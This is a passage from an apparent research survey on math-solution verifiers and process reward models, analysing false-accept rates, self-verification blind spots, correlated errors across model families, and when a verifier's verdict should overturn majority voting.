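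The PRM trained on model-written labels was very lenient. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, it recognised 97.1% of the correct solutions as correct but located the first error in only 24.7% of the flawed ones. The figures for the PRM trained on human labels were 87.3% and 35.7%. In some of the misses, the PRM flagged an error but at the wrong step, so the false-accept rate is lower than the miss rate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports the same weakness in a language model used as a judge, which missed more errors on harder problems. The paper's own PRM, trained without any labels, beat that judge by 8 to 14 points of F1.

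*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that generative reward models often reach the correct verdict through an invalid critique. Training them only on whether the verdict was right can therefore reward invalid critiques, just as final-answer labels can reward solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them matched the judge-labelled one on ProcessBench. They then applied the filter to 3 million solutions, kept half, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%. The 72-billion-parameter judge scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench, so the PRM hadn't just copied its mistakes.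 But the PRM lost its advantage over voting when it scored solutions by a 72-billion-parameter generator, where its accuracy was slightly below the vote's (69.9% against 70.2%).

Agreement probably helps because the two methods miss different errors. If a mistake is easy for a Qwen model to notice, the completer corrects it and the continuation label wrongly marks the step as correct, but the judge catches it. If Qwen models share a misconception, the judge accepts it, but the continuations follow it to an answer that doesn't match the known one. The two labels then disagree, so the filter discards the solution and the PRM isn't taught whether the misconception is right or wrong. This explanation is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues didn't examine which kinds of error the filter removed. Their generator, completer, judge and base model all came from the Qwen family, so we can't tell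 from their results how much difference a judge from another family would have made.

### New problems and a changed generator

A reward model may judge solutions to unfamiliar problems by how they look, which gives fluent wrong solutions an advantage. The evidence that PRMs fail in this way is weak. Lightman and colleagues' PRM still beat majority voting on exams it couldn't have seen. Zhang and colleagues' human-labelled PRM had learned only from MATH problems, but it was still the best of their four at finding errors in solutions to olympiad problems. Wang, Li and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM on GSM8K and MATH, then tested them on a Hungarian school exam marked out of 100. Both improved on the unaided generator when choosing among 256 solutions, and the PRM scored 9 points more than the ORM.

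One exam question shows how each kind of reward model can fail. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the student has to find the 13th term. The ORM gave 0.84 to a wrong solution and 0.73 to one with the right answer, −18, while the PRM ranked them correctly. But as printed in the paper, the solution with the right answer gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between consecutive terms, and the correct sum is 108 + 15d. Unless this is a misprint, the PRM gave 0.85 to a wrong step in a solution that later recovered, the kind of step continuation labels train a PRM to accept.

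Training can also change the generator. Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning for Mistral-7B, then compared the PRM's best-of-256 selection with a plain vote on MATH500. Before training, the PRM was ahead by 2.2 points (37.3% against 35.1%), and afterwards it was behind by 1.2 (41.1% against 42.3%). They suggest that the reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger generator. Another possible reason is that training removed mistakes the PRM could detect and left those it scored highly. However, an ORM that hadn't been used as the reward also fell behind the vote, by 1.0 point, so the generator's general improvement may account for most of the change.

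### Training on the mistakes that fool the reward model

A generator's mistakes are also the best material for training a reward model to catch them, as long as the labels come from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes. Lightman and colleagues built most of PRM800K this way. They sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with their best process reward model (PRM) so far, and had people label the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers, which they call "convincing wrong-answer solutions". The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, whereas a random sample would mostly contain mistakes it could already detect.

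"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested whether choosing convincing wrong-answer solutions for labelling makes training more data-efficient. Repeating the human labelling with random solutions would have been too expensive, so its large process reward model (PRM) supplied the labels instead. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were those the selector found most convincing among the wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The paper estimated that this method was 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection, based on how fast accuracy rose with the amount of data. The largest training set did slightly worse than the trend predicted, possibly because it used 200 of the 1,000 solutions available per problem, which made the selection less varied.

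The next step is to keep retraining the selector so that it selects solutions whose errors it still misses. Lightman and colleagues tried this, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. They had also retrained their large PRM between the ten rounds of human labelling, but had no comparison to show whether this helped.

The 2.6-fold gain is strong evidence for choosing training solutions this way, but weaker evidence that it removes blind spots. Lightman and colleagues measured how often the small models chose a right answer, not whether they stopped accepting the mistakes the generator makes most often. The small models also learned from the large PRM's scores, so they could have learned its errors. Human labels can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong,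 and some of these may be on convincing steps that also fooled the labellers.

Other methods create difficult mistakes automatically. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the reward model still accepts, while the reward model learns to detect them. The label is known because the generator altered the step to make it wrong. However, these errors may differ from those a generator makes when solving a problem, which are the only ones that can win a vote.

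Training can also make a verifier's written criticism more useful. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a solution to a packing problem that wrongly claims at least six squares can be guaranteed. The untrained verifier marked the solution incorrect, but its explanation supported the answer 6. The trained verifier rejected the solution and identified that claim as the flaw.

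### Are step scores or outcome scores more exposed?

Lee and colleagues trained outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) under the same conditions. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the PRM chose better answers than the ORM. The PRM's advantage disappeared on questions from 14 subjects, where Llama-3.1-70B had labelled steps written by Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers flipped some of the PRM800K labels at random, the PRM's accuracy fell sharply. A PRM also has more chances to wrongly reject a good solution as the number of steps grows. Lee and colleagues prove that, if errors on nearby steps are not too strongly correlated, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an ORM, they prove a limit on this error that doesn't depend on length.

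Random flips are a poor guide to the effect of shared errors, which Wilson and colleagues found to be far more damaging in reinforcement learning. The source of the labels probably matters more than whether they apply to steps or to whole solutions. Final-answer labels always mark a popular wrong answer to a training problem as wrong, so the main danger is flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Continuation labels also depend on the known answer, but the completer's ability to recover from a wrong step distorts them. If a model related to the generator labels the steps and nobody checks those labels against known answers, any misconception the two models share goes uncorrected. Step scoring is therefore likely to be less exposed to shared errors than whole-solution scoring when humans label the steps carefully, and more exposed when a related model labels them.

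An experiment with two model families, A and B, could test how reward models come to share a generator's errors. Researchers would sample solutions from a generator in each family and train reward models on a base model from each. They would label the same training solutions by final answer, by human annotation, by sampled continuations and by a model judge, using each family in turn as completer and judge. On new problems where a generator's most common answer is wrong, they would count how often each reward model gives that answer a higher mean score than the right one. If reward models built on A favor A's wrong answers more often than B's, and those built on B show the reverse, they inherit errors from their base models. If reward models trained on labels from an A judge favor A's wrong answers whichever base model they use, they inherit errors from the labels. Comparing the size of this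 effect for step labels and final-answer labels would show which kind of scoring is more susceptible to shared errors.

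## Whether verifiers accept more errors from themselves and related models

Researchers have run a simpler version of this experiment by asking ordinary language models to judge solutions without first training them to do so. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, 963 AIME problems, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication and factual knowledge questions. The models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. The prompt told the verifier to act as a teacher, reason through a student's answer and end with "correct" or "incorrect".

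Lu and colleagues count some pairs of models as different families even though they share a base model. Their DeepSeek models, for example, are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on solutions by its R1 model. If a shared base model leads to shared errors, including these pairs understates the benefit of checking across families.

### Verifier gain

Suppose a system draws solutions one at a time and returns the first one that the verifier accepts, which researchers call rejection sampling. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit by the verifier gain. This is the share of accepted solutions that are right (the precision) minus the share of all solutions that are right (the solver's accuracy). If the solver's accuracy is a, and the verifier accepts a share t of the right solutions and a share f of the wrong ones, then

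gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A verifier from another family accepts 54 of the right solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so its precision is 54/66, or 82%, and the gain is 22 points. When the solver checks its own work, it accepts 57 of the right solutions but also 30 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 57/87, or 66%, and the gain is only 6 points. A verifier's accuracy is a worse guide than its gain, because if a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has zero gain.

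The same acceptance rates can decide a weighted vote. In the earlier case, 35% of the solutions give the right answer and 45% share a wrong one. If each accepted solution counts as one vote, the right answer wins by 0.315 to 0.135 with the verifier from another family. With the self-check it narrowly loses, by 0.3325 to 0.3375, even though the solver accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones.

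Verifier gain can be misleading because it pools the solutions to all the problems in a benchmark. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the rest. The verifier accepts every solution to the easy problems and a random fifth of the solutions to the hard ones. The solver's accuracy is 50%, and 77% of the accepted solutions are right (the verifier's precision), so the gain is 27 points. Yet rejection sampling gets only 50% right, and weighted voting wouldn't benefit either, because the verifier accepts right and wrong solutions to the same problem at the same rate.

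Lu and colleagues compared the predicted gain with the gain from actual rejection sampling for 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted and actual gains were correlated, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore a useful guide to which pairs work better, but the actual gains could still be smaller than predicted.

### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

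Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers. But they also accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions that came from themselves or from other models in their family. Their false-accept rates were slightly lower on solutions from other families. The gain from verification was smallest when models checked their own solutions, where it didn't increase with the model's ability, and largest when they checked solutions from other families.

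Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from checking itself but could add up to 50 points when checking a solver that is right half the time. A strong model is also stronger than many of the solvers it checks in other families, and that advantage alone can help, as the title of *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) implies. The false-accept rate doesn't have the same ceiling, but a strong solver's remaining errors tend to come from hard problems, and other verifiers might miss them too.

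Reasoning training widened the gap between what models gain from checking their own solutions and what they gain from checking those of other model families. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning in both families. Solving accuracy rose by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After post-training, the models accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from self-checks, but they gained more from checking other families, especially in the case of Qwen3.

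Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's.

Checking for mistakes while solving could raise a model's false-accept rate even if the model doesn't favour its own work. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 40 of 100 solutions and can recognise half of these mistakes. If it checks only afterwards, it rejects 20 wrong solutions and accepts 20, for a false-accept rate of 50%. If it also checks while solving, it repairs 20 solutions, and the later check accepts all 20 that are still wrong. The false-accept rate is then 100%, although the model is just as good at recognising mistakes.

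The keyword search is weak evidence for this explanation, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything or changing its answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses suggesting that most such apparent checks have little effect on the final answer.

Which explanation is right doesn't affect the choice between a self-check and another model, since the self-check adds little either way. It matters more for a reward model built on the generator's base model. If models accept solutions because the solutions resemble their own, the reward model may do the same. If the generator has already removed the errors it can recognise, a reward model that learns from labelled solutions may still catch some of the remaining errors.

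### Errors in a model's own reply

Better evidence that reasoning models repair mistakes while solving comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, who planted the same mistake in two places. In one version it was in the user's message. In the other it was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the message),

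where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from 80% of the mistakes in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%.

Fourteen open models without reasoning training could often correct a mistake but failed to do so when it was in their own reply. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across tasks ranging from trivial sums to GSM8K problems and solutions from PRM800K. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 97% on the GSM8K problems.

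Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots, so they correct mistakes in their own replies. This supports the explanation for the small gains from self-checks more directly than keyword counts do.

However, the 64.5% figure does not measure how often a separate verifier accepts its own errors. A verifier normally receives the solution in the user's message, and Tsui's models did much better when the solution appeared there. The planted mistakes also weren't the tested models' own; GPT-4.1 wrote the ones for the GSM8K problems, for example.

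Tsui also tested natural errors, which the models had made in their own solutions and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A verifier might catch more, because it only has to reject a solution, not repair it. But the models may have missed most of these errors because they lacked the knowledge to correct them. A reward model built from the same base could lack that knowledge too, unless its training supplies it.

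### Separating leniency from favouring one's own errors

Lu and colleagues also tested whether verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. They converted solutions from 12 models into vectors that represent the solutions' meaning and measured how similar the vectors were for each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more incorrect solutions when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Across model families, the verifier gain also fell clearly as similarity increased, but within families the gains were too small to show a strong trend.

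Two models can write similar solutions because both usually solve the problem correctly, which leaves fewer solver errors to remove and lowers the possible gain. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second measure of similarity, the probability the verifier assigns to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable that solver's text is in general. Higher similarity was again associated with more false accepts, both within and across families. As similarity increased, the gain fell across families but rose very slightly within them, so the false-accept result is more consistent than the gain result.

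A method from outside mathematics could separate the possible causes of false accepts. In *Verification Mirage*, a study of medical images, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had every verifier judge every model's wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. They then used a regression to estimate how lenient each verifier was in general, how convincing each generator's errors were, and how much more likely each verifier was to accept an error because it was its own.

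For example, suppose model A accepts 80% of its own errors and 60% of model B's, while B accepts 50% of A's errors and 27% of its own. For both verifiers, the odds of accepting an error are about 2.7 times higher when A made it. A's errors are more convincing, and A is more lenient than B, so the regression would show no extra tendency to accept one's own errors, even though A's rates alone look like favouritism. It would show one if B accepted 50% of its own errors too.

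Jin and colleagues also repeated the comparison with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which shows whether a verifier favours everything it produced or is especially likely to accept its own errors. The difference matters for voting because a verifier that favours all of its own model's solutions equally doesn't change which of them wins. Lu and colleagues' averages for self-checks, the same family and other families can't separate these effects, but a similar regression should be possible for their mathematics problems because their verifiers judged the same set of solvers.

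### How often two models make the same mistake

Researchers can compare two models' mistakes on the same questions without using a verifier. Kim and colleagues did this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

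Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature raised the rate at which models chose the same wrong option. The accuracy row below adds up their separate estimates for the two models and for the combination:

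| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, high accuracy in both models was associated with an increase in shared errors about six times as large as the increase associated with a shared developer. Replacing one accurate model with another company's equally accurate model may therefore avoid few shared errors. Some pairs also agreed far more than their names suggest. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

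Shared developers and architectures do not explain why accurate models share more errors. Weak models may guess on many questions, so their wrong answers are spread across the options, while strong models may mostly miss questions with one very plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect, because two models that give the same right answer would then appear to share an error. Kim and colleagues raise another possibility, that models are developing similar internal representations.

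Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, so a shared developer can't explain the trend. Question difficulty is unlikely to be the main cause, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They treat these findings as preliminary.

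Their measure, CAPA, adjusts for the fact that two accurate models often agree by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option when each draws an answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions and always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or 41%. If they are both right on the same 50% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 20%, they agree on 70% and κ is 0.49. If they never gave the same wrong answer, κ would still be 0.15, because they are right on the same questions more often than chance predicts. The measure of Kim and colleagues would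 fall from 67% to zero, so it isolates shared wrong answers better.

### Effects on judging

Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's developer, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge.

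A verifier that re-solves the problem and compares answers would fail in the same way. Suppose it is wrong on half of the problems that the generator gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. At a match rate of 33%, it would accept 17%. But these match rates come from multiple-choice tests. On open-ended math problems, wrong answers match by chance much less often, so a match is stronger evidence of a shared mistake.

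Goel and colleagues had nine judge models assess free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the right answers. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%.

Across all nine judges, more similar models received higher scores. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but the score is the share of all answers the judge accepted, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from correct ones. The accuracy figures also come from the multiple-choice versions, and a model's free-text accuracy could differ.

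### When lower correlation makes little difference

Two models with less correlated errors can still make nearly as many errors together if one of them is less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work this out for two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

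p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate expected if errors were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. Suppose two related models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The joint rate, meaning the share of false claims that both models accept, is then 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers the joint rate to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

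Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. To compare families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a user would learn much more by testing a pair than by checking whether its models come from different families.

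These results don't contradict the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found across families, because the probes judged fixed claims from existing datasets, which neither model had written. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's solutions. Their result is mainly a reason not to treat a different family name as proof that two models' errors are independent.

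They also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed the models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After they adjusted for the models' general tendency to answer "Yes", this check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset.

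A similar check could work for sampled solutions. If a problem has only one right answer and a verifier accepts one solution ending in 42 and another ending in 36, it has accepted at least one wrong solution. The check would miss the worst case for weighted voting, in which the verifier accepts only solutions with the popular wrong answer.

### Training a model to check its own solutions

A model's weakness at checking itself isn't permanent. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones and taking the labels from known answers. They then combined the self-checks with a vote among 32 samples. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after adding the self-checks to the vote:

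| Additional training | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.3% → 3.3% | 52.2% → 52.4% | 22.4% → 22.3% | 14.3% → 10.7% |
| Solving problems | 0.0% → 0.0% | 54.2% → 53.0% | 23.4% → 23.6% | 15.8% → 13.6% |
| Judging its own solutions | 3.3% → **6.7%** | 55.2% → **56.4%** | 25.8% → **27.2%** | 16.2% → 16.2% |

Without training in verification, self-checks made little difference on three benchmarks and lowered accuracy on the fourth, Minerva Math. After training in solving alone, they lowered accuracy on two. After training in verification, they raised accuracy on three benchmarks and did not lower it on the fourth. The gains were small, and the one on AIME 2025 was a single problem out of 30, but they still support Sareen and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to select better answers from its own solutions.

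The training also improved the models' judgement of another model's solutions. On solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a verifier rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it only to solve problems left it at 46.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy, 69.5% and 68.8%. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the self-checks with checks by a verifier from another family, so their results don't show whether a model's own errors are still harder for it to catch.

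### From prompted verifiers to reward models

Most of the verifiers above were only prompted, whereas a reward model is trained on labeled solutions. If a generator often makes a certain mistake on the training problems, final-answer labels usually mark those solutions as wrong. The reward model therefore gets direct evidence of the generator's frequent mistakes, which a prompted verifier lacks. A related reward model trained on the generator's own solutions could thus catch the generator's errors better than an unrelated one that has never seen those solutions. Zhuang and colleagues' module, which was trained this way, improved the vote more than most off-the-shelf reward models did.

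Training may still leave some shared errors. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep preferences from their base models even after identical training, and training labels can't correct a misunderstanding that appears only on new problems. The false-accept rates of prompted verifiers are therefore a reason to test a related reward model for shared errors, but a poor estimate of how many it will have.

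The findings apply much more directly when a prompted model supplies the training labels, as when Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen model judge the steps of other Qwen models' solutions. Lu and colleagues found this kind of checking within a family less effective.

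## Whether a stronger verifier is enough

A user who worries about shared errors can look for a verifier from another model family or for a better one. The argument for a better one is that the generator and verifier share an error only if the verifier makes it too. Gorbett and colleagues note that two models judging the same claims can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. By the same reasoning, if a generator gets 20% of problems wrong and a verifier would misjudge 5%, both can be wrong on at most 5% of the problems, however correlated their errors are.

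The counterargument is that this limit becomes less useful as generators improve. In the worst case, the 5% of problems the verifier gets wrong all lie within the 20% the generator gets wrong, so the verifier misses a quarter of the generator's errors. If the next generator is wrong on only 6% of problems, and these include the same 5%, the verifier misses five out of six errors even though it is no worse than before. Independent errors would rarely overlap this much, but Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A stronger generator may also write more convincing wrong solutions.

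Evidence from judging tasks supports both arguments. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, larger judges mostly showed less favouritism towards models similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B, but it was 0.65 for both Gemma judges, which have 9 and 27 billion parameters.

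Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, measured how much more often pairs of models failed on the same question than its difficulty would predict, giving extra weight to easy questions. The more failures a judge shared with a model, the less often the answers it accepted from that model were right. The rank correlation was 0.51 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and 0.44 on MATH500. Differences in model accuracy may explain part of this correlation, because the answers a judge accepts from a less accurate model are more often wrong even without shared errors.

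When Kuai and colleagues combined the verdicts of three judges on MMLU-Pro, however, accuracy mattered far more than independence. Equal votes gave the right verdict 84.7% of the time, and weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%. Then reducing the weight of judges that shared failures with each other or with the judged model added only 0.1 percentage points.

Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they compared models' own verdicts with those of their probes. The share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell from 13.3% with the models' own verdicts to 9.1% with one type of probe. Nearly all of this drop came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors. Greater accuracy can therefore reduce the number of shared errors without reducing the correlation between errors, at least on fixed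 claims.

### The same solutions with two different checkers

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested the argument for strength directly in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, by changing the checker and keeping everything else the same. Their solvers were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B, and each made four attempts at every problem it received. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 and JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Only GSM8K had all three solvers; the other two sets had Mistral and Gemma. Counting each problem once per solver gives 2,918 instances. The selection then works as follows:

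1. If all four answers agree, return that answer without a check.
2. Otherwise, show the checker one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts.
3. For each solution, the checker quotes the facts from the problem that the method relies on, states whether the solution uses them correctly, checks the method's other conditions, and gives a verdict of sound or flawed.
4. Return the answer of the solution that passes every check. If several pass, choose the one with the most votes, and if none does, keep the majority answer.

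The checker was either the solver itself or gpt-oss-120b. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a free-form check, in which gpt-oss-120b reasoned about the same solutions and picked the one it judged correct, or none.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Structured check by the solver | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Structured check by gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
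| Free-form check by gpt-oss-120b | **94.1%** | **66.0%** | **36.7%** |
| Pass@4 | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

With the structured check, gpt-oss-120b gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points over the vote. The solvers lost 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points by checking their own answers, though the JEEBench loss could be due to chance. Across all instances, gpt-oss-120b corrected 148 wrong votes and overturned 4 right ones, while the solvers corrected 79 wrong votes and overturned 157 right ones.

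The free-form check beat the structured check by another 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues had designed the structured check to make the checker look for evidence before giving a verdict, and they report its worse performance as a negative result. The structured check rarely approved a wrong solution, but the share of right solutions it approved fell from 87% on GSM8K to 61% on MATH500 and 25% on JEEBench. On JEEBench, it approved nothing in 109 of the 138 cases where the vote was wrong and one of the other answers was right. Using only the checker's verdict and ignoring its individual objections gave the same accuracy, so the selection rule wasn't too strict. Agrawal and colleagues couldn't establish why the checker's verdicts became so strict on harder problems.

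The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking the solutions, because a reasoning model can solve the problem itself and pick the solution that matches its answer. Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how often gpt-oss-120b solves the problems alone. If it solves them more often than the whole system picks a right answer, a user would do better to ask it directly and skip the small solvers. They also didn't test using the checker's compute for more votes, though the fourth sample had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

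### Problems with a known trap

About half of the instances used altered problems, designed to produce wrong answers with a known cause. Agrawal and colleagues had a model identify the method a solver would likely use on the original problem and then change one condition. In some altered problems, the old method gives a wrong answer, which they recorded as the trap. In the others, the old method still works but the answer changes, so these problems show whether unfamiliar wording alone makes a solver fail. Two other models had to solve each altered problem without seeing the original, then apply the old method to confirm its effect.

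In one GSM8K problem with a trap, Sara earns 4 dollars for each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. A solution that counts every mowing overstates her earnings by 16 dollars. When a solver checked its own samples, it quoted the clause about the first four times word for word but misread it in the same way as this solution, marking the solution as consistent with the clause and calling it sound.

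On GSM8K, the vote was right on 90.6% of the original problems, 93.6% of the altered problems where the old method still worked, and 79.1% of the altered problems with a trap. Unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't explain why the trap problems were harder. The vote chose the trap answer in 25 of its roughly 62 errors on them. The structured check by gpt-oss-120b gained 8.4 points on the trap problems and 3.8 on the originals. On MATH500, the vote chose the trap answer in only 24 of its about 138 errors on trap problems, so most of those errors had some other cause.

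The altered problems favour gpt-oss-120b, because it was one of the two models that had to solve them before they entered the test. On the original problems alone, which had no such filter, gpt-oss-120b's structured check still gained 3.8 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH500 and 2.8 on JEEBench.

### When a verdict should overturn a vote

A checker's verdict has to outweigh the evidence in the vote. Agrawal and colleagues express both as odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

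1. Let p(v) be the probability that an answer with v votes is right. Its odds are ρ(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(v)).
2. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio of a "sound" verdict, which is the share of right solutions that the checker calls sound divided by the share of wrong solutions that it calls sound.
3. By Bayes' rule, a "sound" verdict multiplies an answer's odds by Λ. A challenger with v_c votes then has odds of Λ · ρ(v_c).
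4. These exceed the odds of the leading answer, which has v_m votes, only if

Λ > ρ(v_m) / ρ(v_c).

On the GSM8K problems set aside for development, answers with one, two and three votes were right 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time, so their odds of being right were about 0.11, 1.04 and 3.50. An answer with one vote needs a likelihood ratio above 32.4 to overturn an answer with three, and above 9.7 to overturn an answer with two. Any ratio above 1 is enough to break a tie.

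When the solvers checked themselves on GSM8K, they called 57.0% of right solutions and 36.5% of wrong ones sound, so Λ was only 1.6. If they call a one-vote answer sound, the probability that it is right rises from 9.7% to about 15%. gpt-oss-120b called 86.7% of right solutions and 1.8% of wrong ones sound, so its Λ was 47.5. Its approval raises the probability to about 84%, which is higher than the 77.8% for an answer with three votes. On MATH500, Λ was 1.3 for the solvers and 11.8 for gpt-oss-120b.

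The criterion is stricter than necessary. Step 4 leaves the leading answer's odds unchanged, but only one answer can be right, so evidence for the challenger is also evidence against the leader. If the verdict on the challenger depends only on whether the challenger is right, the exact condition is Λ > p(v_m) / p(v_c). This has the same form as the earlier condition for weighted voting, in which the ratio of mean scores had to exceed the ratio of vote shares. The thresholds fall from 32.4 to 8.0 and from 9.7 to 5.3, but the solvers' self-checks still fall far short of them. The lower thresholds also fit the MATH500 results. The original criterion required a Λ of 27.9 to overturn a three-to-one vote there, but the structured check overturned five such votes with a Λ of 11.8, and all five votes had been wrong.

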